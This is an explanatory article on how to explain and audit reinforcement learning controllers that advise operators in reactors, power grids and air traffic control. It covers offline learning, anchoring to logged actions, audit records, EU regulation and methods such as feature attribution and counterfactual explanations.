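# Explaining reinforcement learning agents in safety-critical control, and whether tying them to logged operator actions makes them easier to audit

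## Background: how a learned controller advises an operator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from data to choose a sequence of actions that maximizes the total reward. Engineers apply it to control problems such as running a chemical reactor, routing electricity through a grid or keeping aircraft apart. Depending on the setting, the agent can operate the equipment itself or recommend actions to an operator, the trained person in charge of the plant, airspace or patient, who decides whether to carry them out. The operator has to understand a recommendation in time to act on it, and someone else may later have to determine whether it was sound.

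### The parts of a control problem

In a cooled chemical reactor, a reaction gives off heat and a flow of coolant carries it away. Every few minutes the agent receives the *state*, which consists of the temperature, the concentrations and any other instrument readings. It chooses an *action*, such as opening the cooling valve to 60%. The reactor then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that rates the step. *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic with the same loop. The same action in the same state can lead to different next states. In a teaching example from *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), a high coolant flow lowers the temperature by one level with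 90% probability and leaves it unchanged with 10%.

The designers write the reward, so it reflects their priorities and their omissions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) reward a grid-management agent with a weighted sum of three terms: a constant for every step the grid stays in operation (weight 1), a term for overloaded or disconnected lines (0.5), and a penalty for costly changes to generation (0.5). In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) rewarded controllers of a simulated polymer reactor for being close to the set points and for moving towards them, but included no penalty for changing the coolant temperature. Some of the controllers earned high rewards while changing it by several kelvin at every half-hour step.

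A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. To compare actions, many agents estimate a *Q-value* for each one: the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard recursive form:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the policy chooses there, and E the average over possible next states. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chan and colleagues set it to 0.9 with half-hour steps, so a reward five hours ahead counted about a third as much as an immediate one. An agent that uses Q-values normally picks the action with the highest Q-value.

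### Acting and advising

Some agents already act on their own. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated reinforcement learning agents now control processes at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In November 2026 it released a new version of CENTUM, its plant control system, with a function called AI Control. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that the particles in some fusion machines can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second. That leaves no time for advice, so the software PACMAN makes the split-second decisions while people set the goals.

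Slower processes give a person time to decide. At its chemical plants in Marl and Antwerp, Evonik Oxeno uses a system named COMPAS, which has a dashboard that shows operators the most efficient way to run the plant under current conditions. In a November 2026 article, Evonik reports that specific steam consumption fell by around six percent in the first applications and stresses that the operator makes the final decision. Evonik describes COMPAS as a combination of physical simulation and learned models, and the article does not mention reinforcement learning, but a reinforcement learning agent that advised operators would have the same role.

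Work on power grids is still mostly at the testing stage. Marzari and colleagues helped build a benchmark of close to 100 simulated grid tasks with the companies that run transmission networks. They regard explainability as a critical requirement for deployment, because operators will not accept decisions they cannot understand. Mussi and colleagues write for AI4REALNET, a European project that develops AI to work alongside human operators in power grids, railways and air traffic control, with a simulator for each. In intensive care, the operator is a doctor, the action may be a drug dose, and the data come from the records of earlier patients. Levine and colleagues list decision support in healthcare among the main potential uses of learning from records.

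If an agent controls a valve directly, the valve position is the agent's decision. If it only advises an operator, a later investigator has to reconstruct both the agent's recommendation and the operator's response, because the valve position alone does not show whether the operator followed the advice, adjusted it or never looked at it.

### Learning without trial and error

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly tries actions, observes the rewards and revises its policy. Many of its early actions are bad, and on a real reactor a bad action, such as closing the cooling valve completely, could be dangerous. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) calls it infeasible to run partly trained agents on real chemical plants because of safety and cost. The agent must therefore learn from a simulator or from data from the real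 process.

A simulator can produce situations the plant has never been in. Evonik used one because historical data capture only a fraction of a plant's possible states, and its engineers simulated more than one million operating scenarios before training the models. However, Chan and colleagues point out that keeping a dynamic model valid as equipment, feedstocks and operating conditions change takes substantial work at each plant.

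*Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from recorded data only, without trying actions on the real system. Staffing is a reason to use it, as well as safety. According to *HOFLON* (2025), which introduced a method for learning from plant records, start-ups and product changeovers have long depended on a handful of expert operators. Those operators are retiring, and the logs hold part of their remaining skill. Bloor and colleagues list applications to distillation columns, steel rolling and fermentation. In several of these, the agent learned first from data and then kept learning in operation.

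A log for this purpose is a table in which each row holds a state, the action taken, the reward, and the state that followed. Instruments record most of these values, and engineers usually compute the reward from the readings. Chan and colleagues used 100 start-ups of 200 half-hour steps each, which gave about 20,000 rows of temperatures, concentrations, coolant settings, and feeds of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction.

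The *behaviour policy* is the mixture of human and automatic decisions that produced the log. It is rarely one rule, because plant databases contain runs by different operators and by controllers with different tunings, and an engineer who receives the data may not know which was which. (The log of Chan and colleagues contains no human decisions, because an automatic controller with randomly drawn settings ran every start-up.) The engineer also cannot go back and request other actions, so the log contains no results for actions that were never taken. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes offline learning as the case where the analyst receives a fixed log and has no influence over the choices in it.

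### A valve opening that nobody has tried

In a hypothetical example, a reactor is 4 °C above its set point, and the agent has to recommend an opening for the cooling valve. The log holds 200 cases in which the reactor was in this state.

| Valve opening | Logged cases | Share of cases | Learned Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 60% | 10 |
| 60% | 70 | 35% | 12 |
| 80% | 10 | 5% | 15 |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 20 |

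The agent recommends 95%, the one opening in the table that no operator has ever used in this state.

The controller can assign a value to a 95% opening because it fits a function to the log, and that function returns a number for every opening between 0 and 100%. Many recorded outcomes constrain this number at 50% and 60%, and ten do at 80%, but none do at 95%. The learned value of 20 at 95% is higher than the value of about 17 given by extending a straight line through the values at 60% and 80%.

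Picking the action with the highest estimated value adds to the risk, because some uncertain estimates are too high by chance and the highest is likely to be one of them. An agent that learned on the live plant would open the valve to 95%, observe the result and correct its estimate, but an agent trained offline gets no such correction. Bloor and colleagues describe how the error then grows during training. The agent computes each value from the highest estimated value in the next state, so an inflated estimate feeds into the estimates for the states that lead to it.

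Still, the figure of 20 may be right. Perhaps the operators kept to 50% and 60% out of habit, and a wide opening brings the temperature back sooner without causing problems. Or perhaps they avoided wide openings because strong cooling can slow the reaction so far that unreacted material builds up and later releases its heat all at once. The operator at the console sees the same recommendation and number in either case.

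Chan and colleagues saw a similar situation on their simulated reactor. In all 100 logged start-ups the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, although the controller could set it anywhere from 280 to 400 K. When their new controller simply took the action with the highest predicted return (the discounted sum of rewards), 13 of 15 runs failed. In those runs it turned the coolant up to 400 K after a median of ten hours, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. The prediction model had no data near 400 K, so it defaulted to the average return in the training data, which happened to be higher than its predictions for the alternatives. The same kind of model predicted returns almost perfectly on five logged runs held out of training (R² of 0.978, where 1 is a perfect fit), so its accuracy on logged data did not show how it would behave outside the logged range.

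When the controller was penalized for actions whose outcome the model could not predict with confidence, none of 15 runs failed, and the worst run earned more than the best run in the log (13,398 against 12,327). No run failed under a weaker penalty either, although the controller spent a median of 42% of its steps in the first 20 hours outside the region that the data covered. These results all come from one simulator with one starting state. They show that an untried action can be an improvement or cause a failure, but they give little evidence of how often either happens in a real plant.

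Importance sampling, the basic statistical method for estimating a new policy's value from logged data, cannot estimate the value of opening the valve to 95% from the 200 cases. It weights each logged outcome by the probability that the new policy would choose the logged action, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy would. A policy that always opens the valve to 95% never chooses 50%, 60% or 80%, so all 200 cases receive a weight of zero and the estimate contains no information. Bloor and colleagues raise the same problem for industrial controllers, most of which always choose the same action in the same state.

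### Why the reason for an action lies in the future

A classification is easier to explain than a controller's advice. If a program labels a photograph of a weld as cracked, the grounds for the label are in the photograph. An inspector can look at the part of the image that most affected the label and, if in doubt, cut the weld open.

A Q-value of 15 for opening the valve to 80% cannot be explained by the present state alone. It adds up rewards from future states, which depend on actions not yet taken. The agent may rate 80% above 50% because strong cooling now lets the valve return to its usual position soon, whereas mild cooling would require a long correction. An explanation that lists the most influential readings, such as temperature and feed rate, can be correct and still omit this reason. On the grid tasks of Marzari and colleagues, the horizon is typically a month in five-minute steps,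 or about 8,600 decisions, and a change made at noon may bring a benefit only at the evening peak.

The value of an action also depends on who makes the later decisions. Under the standard definition, the agent keeps following its own policy. Chan and colleagues instead estimate the return from one new action followed by the historical operating practice. A value of 15 can therefore mean "open to 80% and keep taking the agent's advice" or "open to 80% and then run the reactor as usual". This difference matters in practice because an operator may accept the first recommendation and reject the next three. The standard value of the first recommendation is then based on later actions that the operator does not take.

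Hindsight has limited use in judging the operator's decision. The outcome is known only for the opening the operator chose, so there is no way to know what would have happened at 60%. A sound decision can also end badly, for example because a pump failed an hour later.

### Two forms of anchoring

One response is *anchoring*, which covers any method that ties recommendations to what operators have done before. Its supporters can claim that it makes recommendations easier to audit, meaning easier for someone other than the operator on duty to check. This is somewhat plausible, because an auditor who asks why the agent recommended 80% can pull ten recorded cases from the archive, while an auditor who asks about 95% finds only a fitted function and a number.

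Tying an agent to logged actions can mean two things. The agent can stay close to those actions, meaning that its training, or a rule applied when it chooses, discourages or forbids actions that are rare in the log. The agent in the valve example would then recommend 80% instead of 95%, or 60% if its designers thought ten cases were too few. A system can instead cite logged cases by showing them next to the recommendation they support. For 80%, it might display the ten earlier cases and the temperatures that followed each.

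A system can stay close to logged operator actions without citing logged cases, and vice versa. An agent that never leaves the logged range may still recommend 80% without citing a case. A system that cites cases may recommend 95% and offer the ten cases at 80% as the nearest precedents, leaving the auditor to judge whether they are near enough. Staying close limits what the agent can recommend, while citing gives the auditor something to examine, so each needs its own evidence that it works.

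An action is not necessarily good just because operators have often chosen it. Operators chose 50% in 120 of the 200 cases, yet it has the lowest learned value of the four actions. An operator may well accept a recommendation of 60% because it looks familiar, and report trust in the system, without knowing why the agent did not recommend 80%.

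## What operators and auditors need from an explanation

An explanation that satisfies the operator at the console may be of little use to the engineer who has to approve the agent or to an investigator reconstructing an accident, because they have different questions and very different amounts of time to answer them.

### Three users of an explanation

Operators have to make decisions while the process they control keeps running. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the UK's en route air traffic control company, NATS, has trained a reinforcement learning agent to recommend turns and altitude changes. Its case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, lists what a controller would want to know about a recommendation: why this instruction for this aircraft, why now, and why a turn of this size. The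 answer has to come within seconds and fit the standard phrases of air traffic control, because the controller passes the instruction to the pilot by radio. A longer explanation can make things worse by taking the controller's attention away from the traffic.

The engineer who approves a policy may have weeks to review it, but has to consider every state the agent might meet. They want to know which readings the agent responds to, where it is uncertain, and what it gives up when two objectives conflict. If the Bluebird agent recommends an unnecessarily sharp turn, the cause may be how its reward weights staying on route relative to keeping aircraft apart. That weighting affects all its other recommendations too, so explaining one turn is not enough. An engineer can also test a policy against known hazards before anyone uses it, as researchers did with the AI Clinician, which recommends drug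 doses for sepsis.

An investigator works backwards from an event. They have time but were not present, and need to establish what data the agent received, what it recommended, what the screen showed and what the operator did. A regulator supervising a trial does similar work across many recommendations. In the Bluebird case, the regulator would want evidence relating the agent's behaviour to the standards for human controllers.

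*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions, or a single action. Operators mostly need explanations of single actions, while engineers mostly need explanations of the policy. Investigators often need explanations of sequences, because accidents tend to develop over several decisions. A method that explains one of these well may not help with the others.

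### Trust, acceptance and other measures

Studies of explanations measure several different things, and good results on one of them often serve as evidence for another.

| Term | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The operator knows what the agent responds to and can predict its behaviour | Change a reading and ask the operator to predict the new recommendation |
| Trust | The operator's belief that the agent deserves confidence | Ratings on a questionnaire |
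| Acceptance | The decision to carry out a recommendation | Share of recommendations that operators carry out |
| Reliance | What operators do with recommendations over time, including how far they check them | Compare the acceptance of sound and unsound recommendations |
| Fidelity | The degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the recommendation | Change the factor that the explanation names and see whether the recommendation changes |
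| Audit | A check, by someone other than the operator on duty, of what the agent recommended, on what basis, and whether that basis was sound | Give auditors records with planted errors, then count the errors they find and the time they take |

Trust and acceptance are the easiest to measure, and experiments with air traffic controllers have often reported acceptance. But an acceptance rate alone does not measure whether operators decided correctly. Suppose operators in a simulator receive 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 unsound. Without explanations, they accept 64 of the sound ones and 6 of the unsound ones. With explanations, they accept 74 and 18. Acceptance rises from 70% to 92%, but correct decisions (accepting a sound recommendation or rejecting an unsound one) fall from 78 to 76, and operators carry out three times as many unsound recommendations.

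Operators' trust in an agent can also differ from their reliance on it. An overloaded operator may follow an agent without trusting it because they have no time to work out an alternative, while another may rate the agent highly and still check every recommendation by hand. Testing whether operators understand an agent requires asking them to predict what it will do, because those who say they understand it may only mean that its explanations are easy to read. An explanation can accurately describe a bad decision, so its fidelity does not make the recommendation sound.

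### A familiar explanation for a wrong recommendation

Suppose the agent in the valve example recommends opening the valve to 60% and displays the explanation "Temperature high. Operators chose 60% in 70 similar cases." The operator learned the same response in training and accepts the recommendation within five seconds. But the feed pump has slowed to half its normal rate, so the reaction is producing less heat and an opening of 50% would be enough. At 60% the reactor cools too far and unreacted material starts to build up. The agent did not allow for the slower feed because the flow meter was stuck at its normal reading.

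On a questionnaire after the shift, the operator rates their trust in the agent at six out of seven. When an interviewer asks what the agent would have recommended at half the feed rate, the operator answers 60%. An engineer then reruns the agent on the stored inputs. Lowering the temperature reading by 2 °C leaves the recommendation at 60%, but halving the feed reading, which the explanation did not mention, changes it to 50%.

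Acceptance and trust were high, understanding and fidelity were low, and the recommendation was wrong. The sentence about the 70 cases was true, but the feed rate had been normal in all of them. The recommendation was still easy to audit because the plant had stored the inputs and the agent's version, which let the engineer find both the stuck meter and the fault in the explanation. If the explanation had included the feed rate but the plant had stored nothing, the operator might have caught the error at the console, but an investigator would have struggled to establish its cause.

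### Five audit questions

An audit of a single recommendation comes down to five questions, each of which needs its own records.

| Question | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Can an auditor reproduce the recommendation? | Version of the policy and its software; inputs exactly as the agent received them, with times; any random numbers it used |
| 2. What was it based on? | Alternatives considered and their Q-values; the reward function; the explanation on the screen; cited cases |
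| 3. Did that basis turn out well? | What followed each cited case, and similar cases that the system did not show; for a Q-value, earlier predictions and actual results |
| 4. Did the data cover the situation? | A copy of the training log; the number of logged cases close to this state and action; any warning that the agent was outside its range |
| 5. Who accepted or overrode it, and why? | The operator's identity, response and response time; the action carried out; the reason given |

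Reproducing a recommendation is simplest when the policy no longer changes. The Bluebird case study describes a trial with a frozen policy, so a version number would identify the policy. If an agent keeps learning in operation, as some of the industrial agents in the survey by Bloor and colleagues did, every update creates another version to store. Some policies assign each action a probability and choose at random, so the same inputs can lead to different recommendations. Reproduction can also fail if the archive holds averaged or corrected readings, because the agent may never have received those values. In the valve example, an archive that had replaced the stuck reading with the true feed rate would have hidden the cause of the error.

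A record of the basis for a recommendation should include the actions the agent rejected. If it recommended 80% with a Q-value of 15, an auditor would want to know whether the value for 60% was 12 or 14.9. The auditor also needs the design history. As *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* points out, knowing which inputs drove a recommendation is less useful if nobody recorded why the designers chose those inputs or how they weighted the reward.

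To judge whether the basis for a recommendation turned out well, the auditor uses evidence that existed before the recommendation, not what happened afterwards. If the agent relied on ten earlier cases at 80%, the auditor checks whether the temperature returned to its set point in those ten without later problems. If the agent relied only on a fitted Q-value, the auditor needs to know how well its earlier predictions matched the results in comparable states.

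Coverage depends on what the log contained when the agent learned from it. In the valve example, a count of zero cases at 95% quickly shows that the situation was new to the agent. If the plant has since added thousands of cases and kept no copy of the old log, the auditor can no longer tell which situations were new.

The operator's reason is the hardest item to record. A button press records the time and the choice, but an operator in a hurry may pick the first reason on a menu, and one who accepts the agent's recommendation usually gives no reason. Response times help a little. Accepting after one second suggests that the operator did not read a five-line explanation, although they may already have decided on the same action.

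Tying an agent's recommendations to logged operator actions could help show which past actions a recommendation is based on, what those actions led to, and how well the log covers the current situation. It doesn't help with reproducing a recommendation or recording the operator's response. Those depend on record keeping, and a plant can keep the same records for an agent that isn't tied to past actions.

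### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system could present a risk and support monitoring once it is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. An electricity company could therefore probably comply without storing the alternatives that an agent considered, their Q-values, or an operator's reason for overriding the agent.

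Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organization that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's limitations, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". The provider's technical documentation under Annex IV must state what the system is designed to optimize, which for a reinforcement learning agent means its reward.

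Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence of compliance, and it could even be a sign that operators rely on the system too much.

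Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for some investigations. If repeated strong cooling damaged a reactor over two years, the deployer could lawfully have deleted the logs of the earliest recommendations before anyone noticed the damage.

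Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, so a household that loses its heating after an operator follows an agent's advice has no right to an explanation under Article 86. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only as regulated products, such as many medical devices, so an intensive care patient may not have the right either. The Act's provisions for critical infrastructure are directed at operators, deployers and authorities.

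Many control systems may not be high-risk. Annex III's infrastructure entry covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical reactors are not on the list, although an agent could still qualify as a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment, such as certain pressure equipment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since narrowed the definition of a safety component. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance and performance optimization, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that advises operators on saving steam could be excluded or included, and how much it matters that an operator can refuse the advice is unclear under the definition.

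The same regulation postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12 to 14 and 26 are not yet binding. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An exempt agent that engineers retrain on new logs every few months would lose its exemption if retraining counts as a significant change.

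None of these articles requires a system to support a recommendation with precedents. A provider could use logged cases to help deployers interpret the output under Article 13, but could also use a different kind of explanation.

### Explainability in European aviation rules

Air traffic control falls under separate rules. When the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it has to take into account the AI Act's technical requirements, which include Articles 12 to 14 but not the deployers' duties in Article 26. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for this purpose. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

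For now, applicants have non-binding guidance from EASA, in a concept paper whose second issue came out in 2024. The paper separates explanations by their users, covering operational explainability, for the person using the system, under human factors, and explainability for development and post-operations analysis under assurance of the system itself. For post-operations analysis, applicants should record the data needed to explain both the system's behaviour and its interaction with the user.

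The second issue covers only a first set of machine learning techniques. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue that adds reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. European guidance on explaining a reinforcement learning agent to a controller is therefore still provisional.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. EASA also warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need. It does not ask for precedents. An applicant who wanted to use them would have to show that they suit the controller's task.

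### The Bluebird agent as an assurance argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property. It divides that claim into narrower arguments and attaches evidence to each. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* outlines such a case for a hypothetical trial in one sector of London's airspace. The agent would watch live traffic and recommend instructions, and a controller would accept, modify or override them. So far the agent has worked only in a digital model of the airspace, which draws on more than 20 million recorded flights.

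The claim is that the agent's behaviour during the trial can be explained as fully as controllers, engineers and regulators each need. One supporting argument would use the agent's reward, which combines route-keeping, separation and a penalty for excessive commands. Engineers would vary the weights on these terms and examine how the policy's trade-offs between them change. Another argument would address the controller's workload, since an accurate explanation could still be unsafe if it slows the controller down. The evidence would come from simulator trials that compare response times with and without explanations.

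A further argument relies on monitoring. Before the trial, assessors would map the situations the agent handles well, using exercises adapted from the training of human controllers. They have already used this method on rule-based and optimization-based agents. During the trial, software would check for unfamiliar traffic, uncertainty in the policy, and sudden drops in the agent's estimate of future reward. The last part of the case is governance, which covers defined roles, criteria for stopping the trial, version control, and records of every recommendation and response.

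The estimate of future reward is a doubtful basis for an alarm. According to the case study, a low estimate does not mean that the agent will fail, and researchers would have to test how the estimate relates to safety margins. Conversely, the polymer reactor of Chan and colleagues overheated while the estimate was high, so an alarm triggered only by low estimates could have missed the danger. The detector for unfamiliar traffic would therefore have to work independently of the estimate.

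For an auditor, governance is probably the strongest part of the case, though it gives limited support to the claim about explainability. Good records and the power to stop the trial can limit the harm from an agent that nobody understands, but they do not show that a controller could understand its recommendations in time. The case study leaves open whether an agent that performs well should count as safe if its developers cannot fully explain it. It also warns that if the reward omits a rare but critical danger, the agent will be consistently wrong in a way that explanations alone may not expose.

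The agent's network is small, with about 8,320 parameters, but its designers are still investigating which explanation methods to use. One candidate is to show controllers representative traffic situations, some in which the agent behaves as expected and some in which it does not. These would illustrate the agent's own behaviour rather than precedents from controllers' past decisions, because the agent learned by trial and error in the simulator. The proposed case shows that engineers can plan for much of an audit without tying the agent to records of controllers' past actions, by storing the frozen policy, its inputs and the controllers' responses. An auditor who asked whether controllers had tried the same instruction in similar traffic, and what had followed, would need to search NATS's flight records separately.

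## Methods that explain a sequential decision without citing the log

Most methods for explaining a recommendation use the policy, its reward or a model of the process, without referring to operators' past actions. They mainly help an auditor find out what a recommendation was based on. To compare them, suppose the designers limit the valve agent to openings that operators used often, so that it recommends 60% when the reactor is 4 °C above its set point. Six kinds of explanation could accompany this recommendation.

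| Method | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The policy and a baseline state for comparison | The high temperature adds 20 percentage points to the opening |
| Reward decomposition | A reward made up of separate terms | Compared with 50%, an opening of 60% gains 4 points on temperature and loses 2 on energy |
| Counterfactual explanation | A policy that an engineer can rerun | At half the feed rate, the agent would recommend 50% |
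| Causal chain | A graph of causes and effects in the process | Opening to 60% now makes it possible to return to 50% before the feed increases |
| Surrogate tree | A record of the agent's own decisions | If the temperature is more than 3 °C too high and the feed is normal, open to 60% |
| Shield explanation | A model of the process and a safety limit | An opening of 95% is blocked because it carries a 3.9% risk of an accident, and the limit is 2% |

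### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input reading a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP, a widely used version, takes its scores from a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. For the valve agent, the members are the readings and the earnings are the recommended opening:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

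Here φᵢ is the score of reading i, n is the number of readings, and the sum runs over every set S of readings that does not include i. v(S) is the opening the agent would recommend if the readings in S had their current values and the others had *baseline* values, which the analyst chooses. The score is the average change in the recommendation when reading i switches from its baseline to its current value, over every order in which the readings could switch. The scores add up to the difference between the actual recommendation and the one the agent would make with every reading at its baseline.

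Suppose the agent has only two readings and recommends these openings:

| | Half the normal feed | Normal feed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at set point | 34% | 40% |
| Temperature 4 °C too high | 50% | 60% |

The current recommendation is 60%. If the baseline is normal operation, with the temperature at its set point and a normal feed, the temperature scores 20 and the feed scores 0, because the current feed reading matches the baseline. If the baseline has half the normal feed instead, the same policy and readings give the temperature a score of 18 (the average of 16 and 20) and the feed a score of 8 (the average of 6 and 10).

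In the earlier example, the flow meter was stuck at its normal reading. With normal operation as the baseline, the feed would therefore score exactly zero. The display would attribute the whole recommendation to temperature, and the operator would have no reason to check the flow meter. The calculation would be correct, so an auditor who reviews such scores also needs to know the baseline.

To explain a choice between openings of 60% and 50%, the analyst should also attribute the difference between their Q-values to the inputs, rather than the Q-value for 60% alone. A high temperature might raise or lower the Q-values of all openings by the same amount. It would then score highly in an explanation of the Q-value for 60% without having influenced the choice.

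Twenty readings give more than a million sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample. Many of the sets also mix current and baseline values into states the plant could never be in, such as a high feed flow with the feed pump switched off. The agent's output in such a state is as poorly supported by data as its value for a 95% opening.

For agents that work from images, *saliency maps* highlight the pixels that most affect the output. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies that cast doubt on these maps. In one, some methods produced the same maps after the researchers randomized the network's parameters, so the maps could not have depended on what the network had learned. In the other, the researchers concluded that saliency maps can mislead people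 about an agent and should not be used alone as explanations.

### Reward decomposition

Feature attribution covers only the present readings. Reward decomposition splits the Q-value, which includes later rewards, into parts. If the reward is the sum of a temperature term and an energy term, the agent can learn a separate value for each:

T(s, a) = r(temperature) + γ · E[T(s′, a′)]

C(s, a) = r(energy) + γ · E[C(s′, a′)]

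The ordinary Q-value is T + C, provided both equations use the same a′, the action that the agent's policy would choose in the next state. If the temperature part were computed using the best later actions for temperature and the energy part using the best ones for energy, the two would be based on different action sequences and their sum would be too high.

| Valve opening | Temperature | Energy | Q-value |
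|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | −1 | 10 |
| 60% | 15 | −3 | 12 |

The agent scores the 60% opening 2 points higher than the other because it gains 4 points on temperature and loses 2 on energy. The operator can dispute this specific trade-off, for example because cooling water is scarce that night. An engineer can see how much the choice depends on the weights. If energy counted twice as much and the later actions stayed the same, both openings would score 9.

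Decomposition also gives an auditor predictions to check. If the operators followed the agent's advice, the auditor can compare the predicted temperature and energy parts with the rewards that followed and see whether either prediction is regularly too high.

The method can show only the terms that the designers put in the reward. For Chan and colleagues' controllers, it would not have shown the large swings in coolant temperature, because the reward did not penalize them. Splitting an uncertain Q-value into terms also doesn't make it more reliable. The Q-value of 20 for an untried opening of 95% might split into 26 for temperature and −6 for energy, but both numbers would be extrapolations.

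Safety limits are often separate from the reward. For such cases, *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) trains two value functions for a finished policy, one for its future task reward and one for the future cost of safety violations. Neither requires access to the policy's internal structure. The system displays both values on a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action.

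To test the system, Shefin and colleagues showed 270 students and online participants videos of a simulated agent steering around obstacles. The participants also saw the two numbers for the riskiest states, the graph without the numbers, or both. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. Attack software forced harmful actions on some of the agents, which had no protection.

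| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers only | 48% | 69% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with numbers | 60% | 77% |

For the agents in most danger, adding the risk numbers to the graph did not help participants. The numbers could also mislead when shown alone. For one pair of agents, only 40% of the participants who saw just the numbers picked the safer agent, compared with 83% of those who saw the graph. Every group received some explanation, so the study did not measure how much any of the explanations helps compared with having none.

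### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the agent chose one action instead of another, as the comparison of 60% and 50% does. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the state that would have changed the agent's action. With the stuck flow meter, the statement "At half the feed rate, the agent would recommend 50%" would have been more useful than an attribution score, because the operator would have known which reading to verify before accepting the advice.

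Contrast can also shorten the description of a whole policy. A plant already has a standard procedure, so an explanation could list only the situations where the agent departs from it. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether this saves effort. Participants memorized a simple rule for moving through a maze, then used decision trees to predict an agent's moves. Some trees gave the agent's action in every case, while others used "same as" the memorized rule wherever the two agreed. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones had nine or ten.

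Participants answered faster with the complete trees when both kinds of tree were large and when the complete tree was smaller. The contrastive tree had no significant advantage even when it was smaller. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, without significant differences. One likely reason the contrastive trees didn't help is that the reader has to recall the other rule and apply it. An experienced operator would know a plant procedure much better than these participants knew a rule they had just learned, but the procedure would also be longer. The experiment didn't test explanations of a single choice, such as 60% over 50%. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions twice, which suggests that some people find decision trees of any kind hard to read.

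A counterfactual explanation shows an alternative state, which a system can either look up or generate. Olson and colleagues compared both approaches on the video game Space Invaders. Their nearest-neighbour method searched 25 million recorded frames of the agent's play for the most similar situation in which it had acted differently. Their generative method used neural networks to alter the current frame just enough to change the agent's action.

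Sixty participants had to work out which of two agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not detect the position of its own ship, but it scored about as well as the other. Participants guessed once after watching videos and again after studying 20 explanations.

| Explanation | Correct after videos | Correct after explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated states | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
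| Nearest recorded states | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The decline with recorded states could be due to chance, but there was clearly no improvement. With generated states, 60% of participants also identified the specific flaw, which none of them had done from the videos. This task is close to an audit because participants had to find a planted fault instead of rating how much they liked an explanation.

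The recorded frames often differed from the current one in many ways. Some came from a restarted game or contained far more aliens, which made it hard to tell which difference had changed the action. The two methods also chose the alternative action by different rules, so the source of the frames may not explain the whole gap between them.

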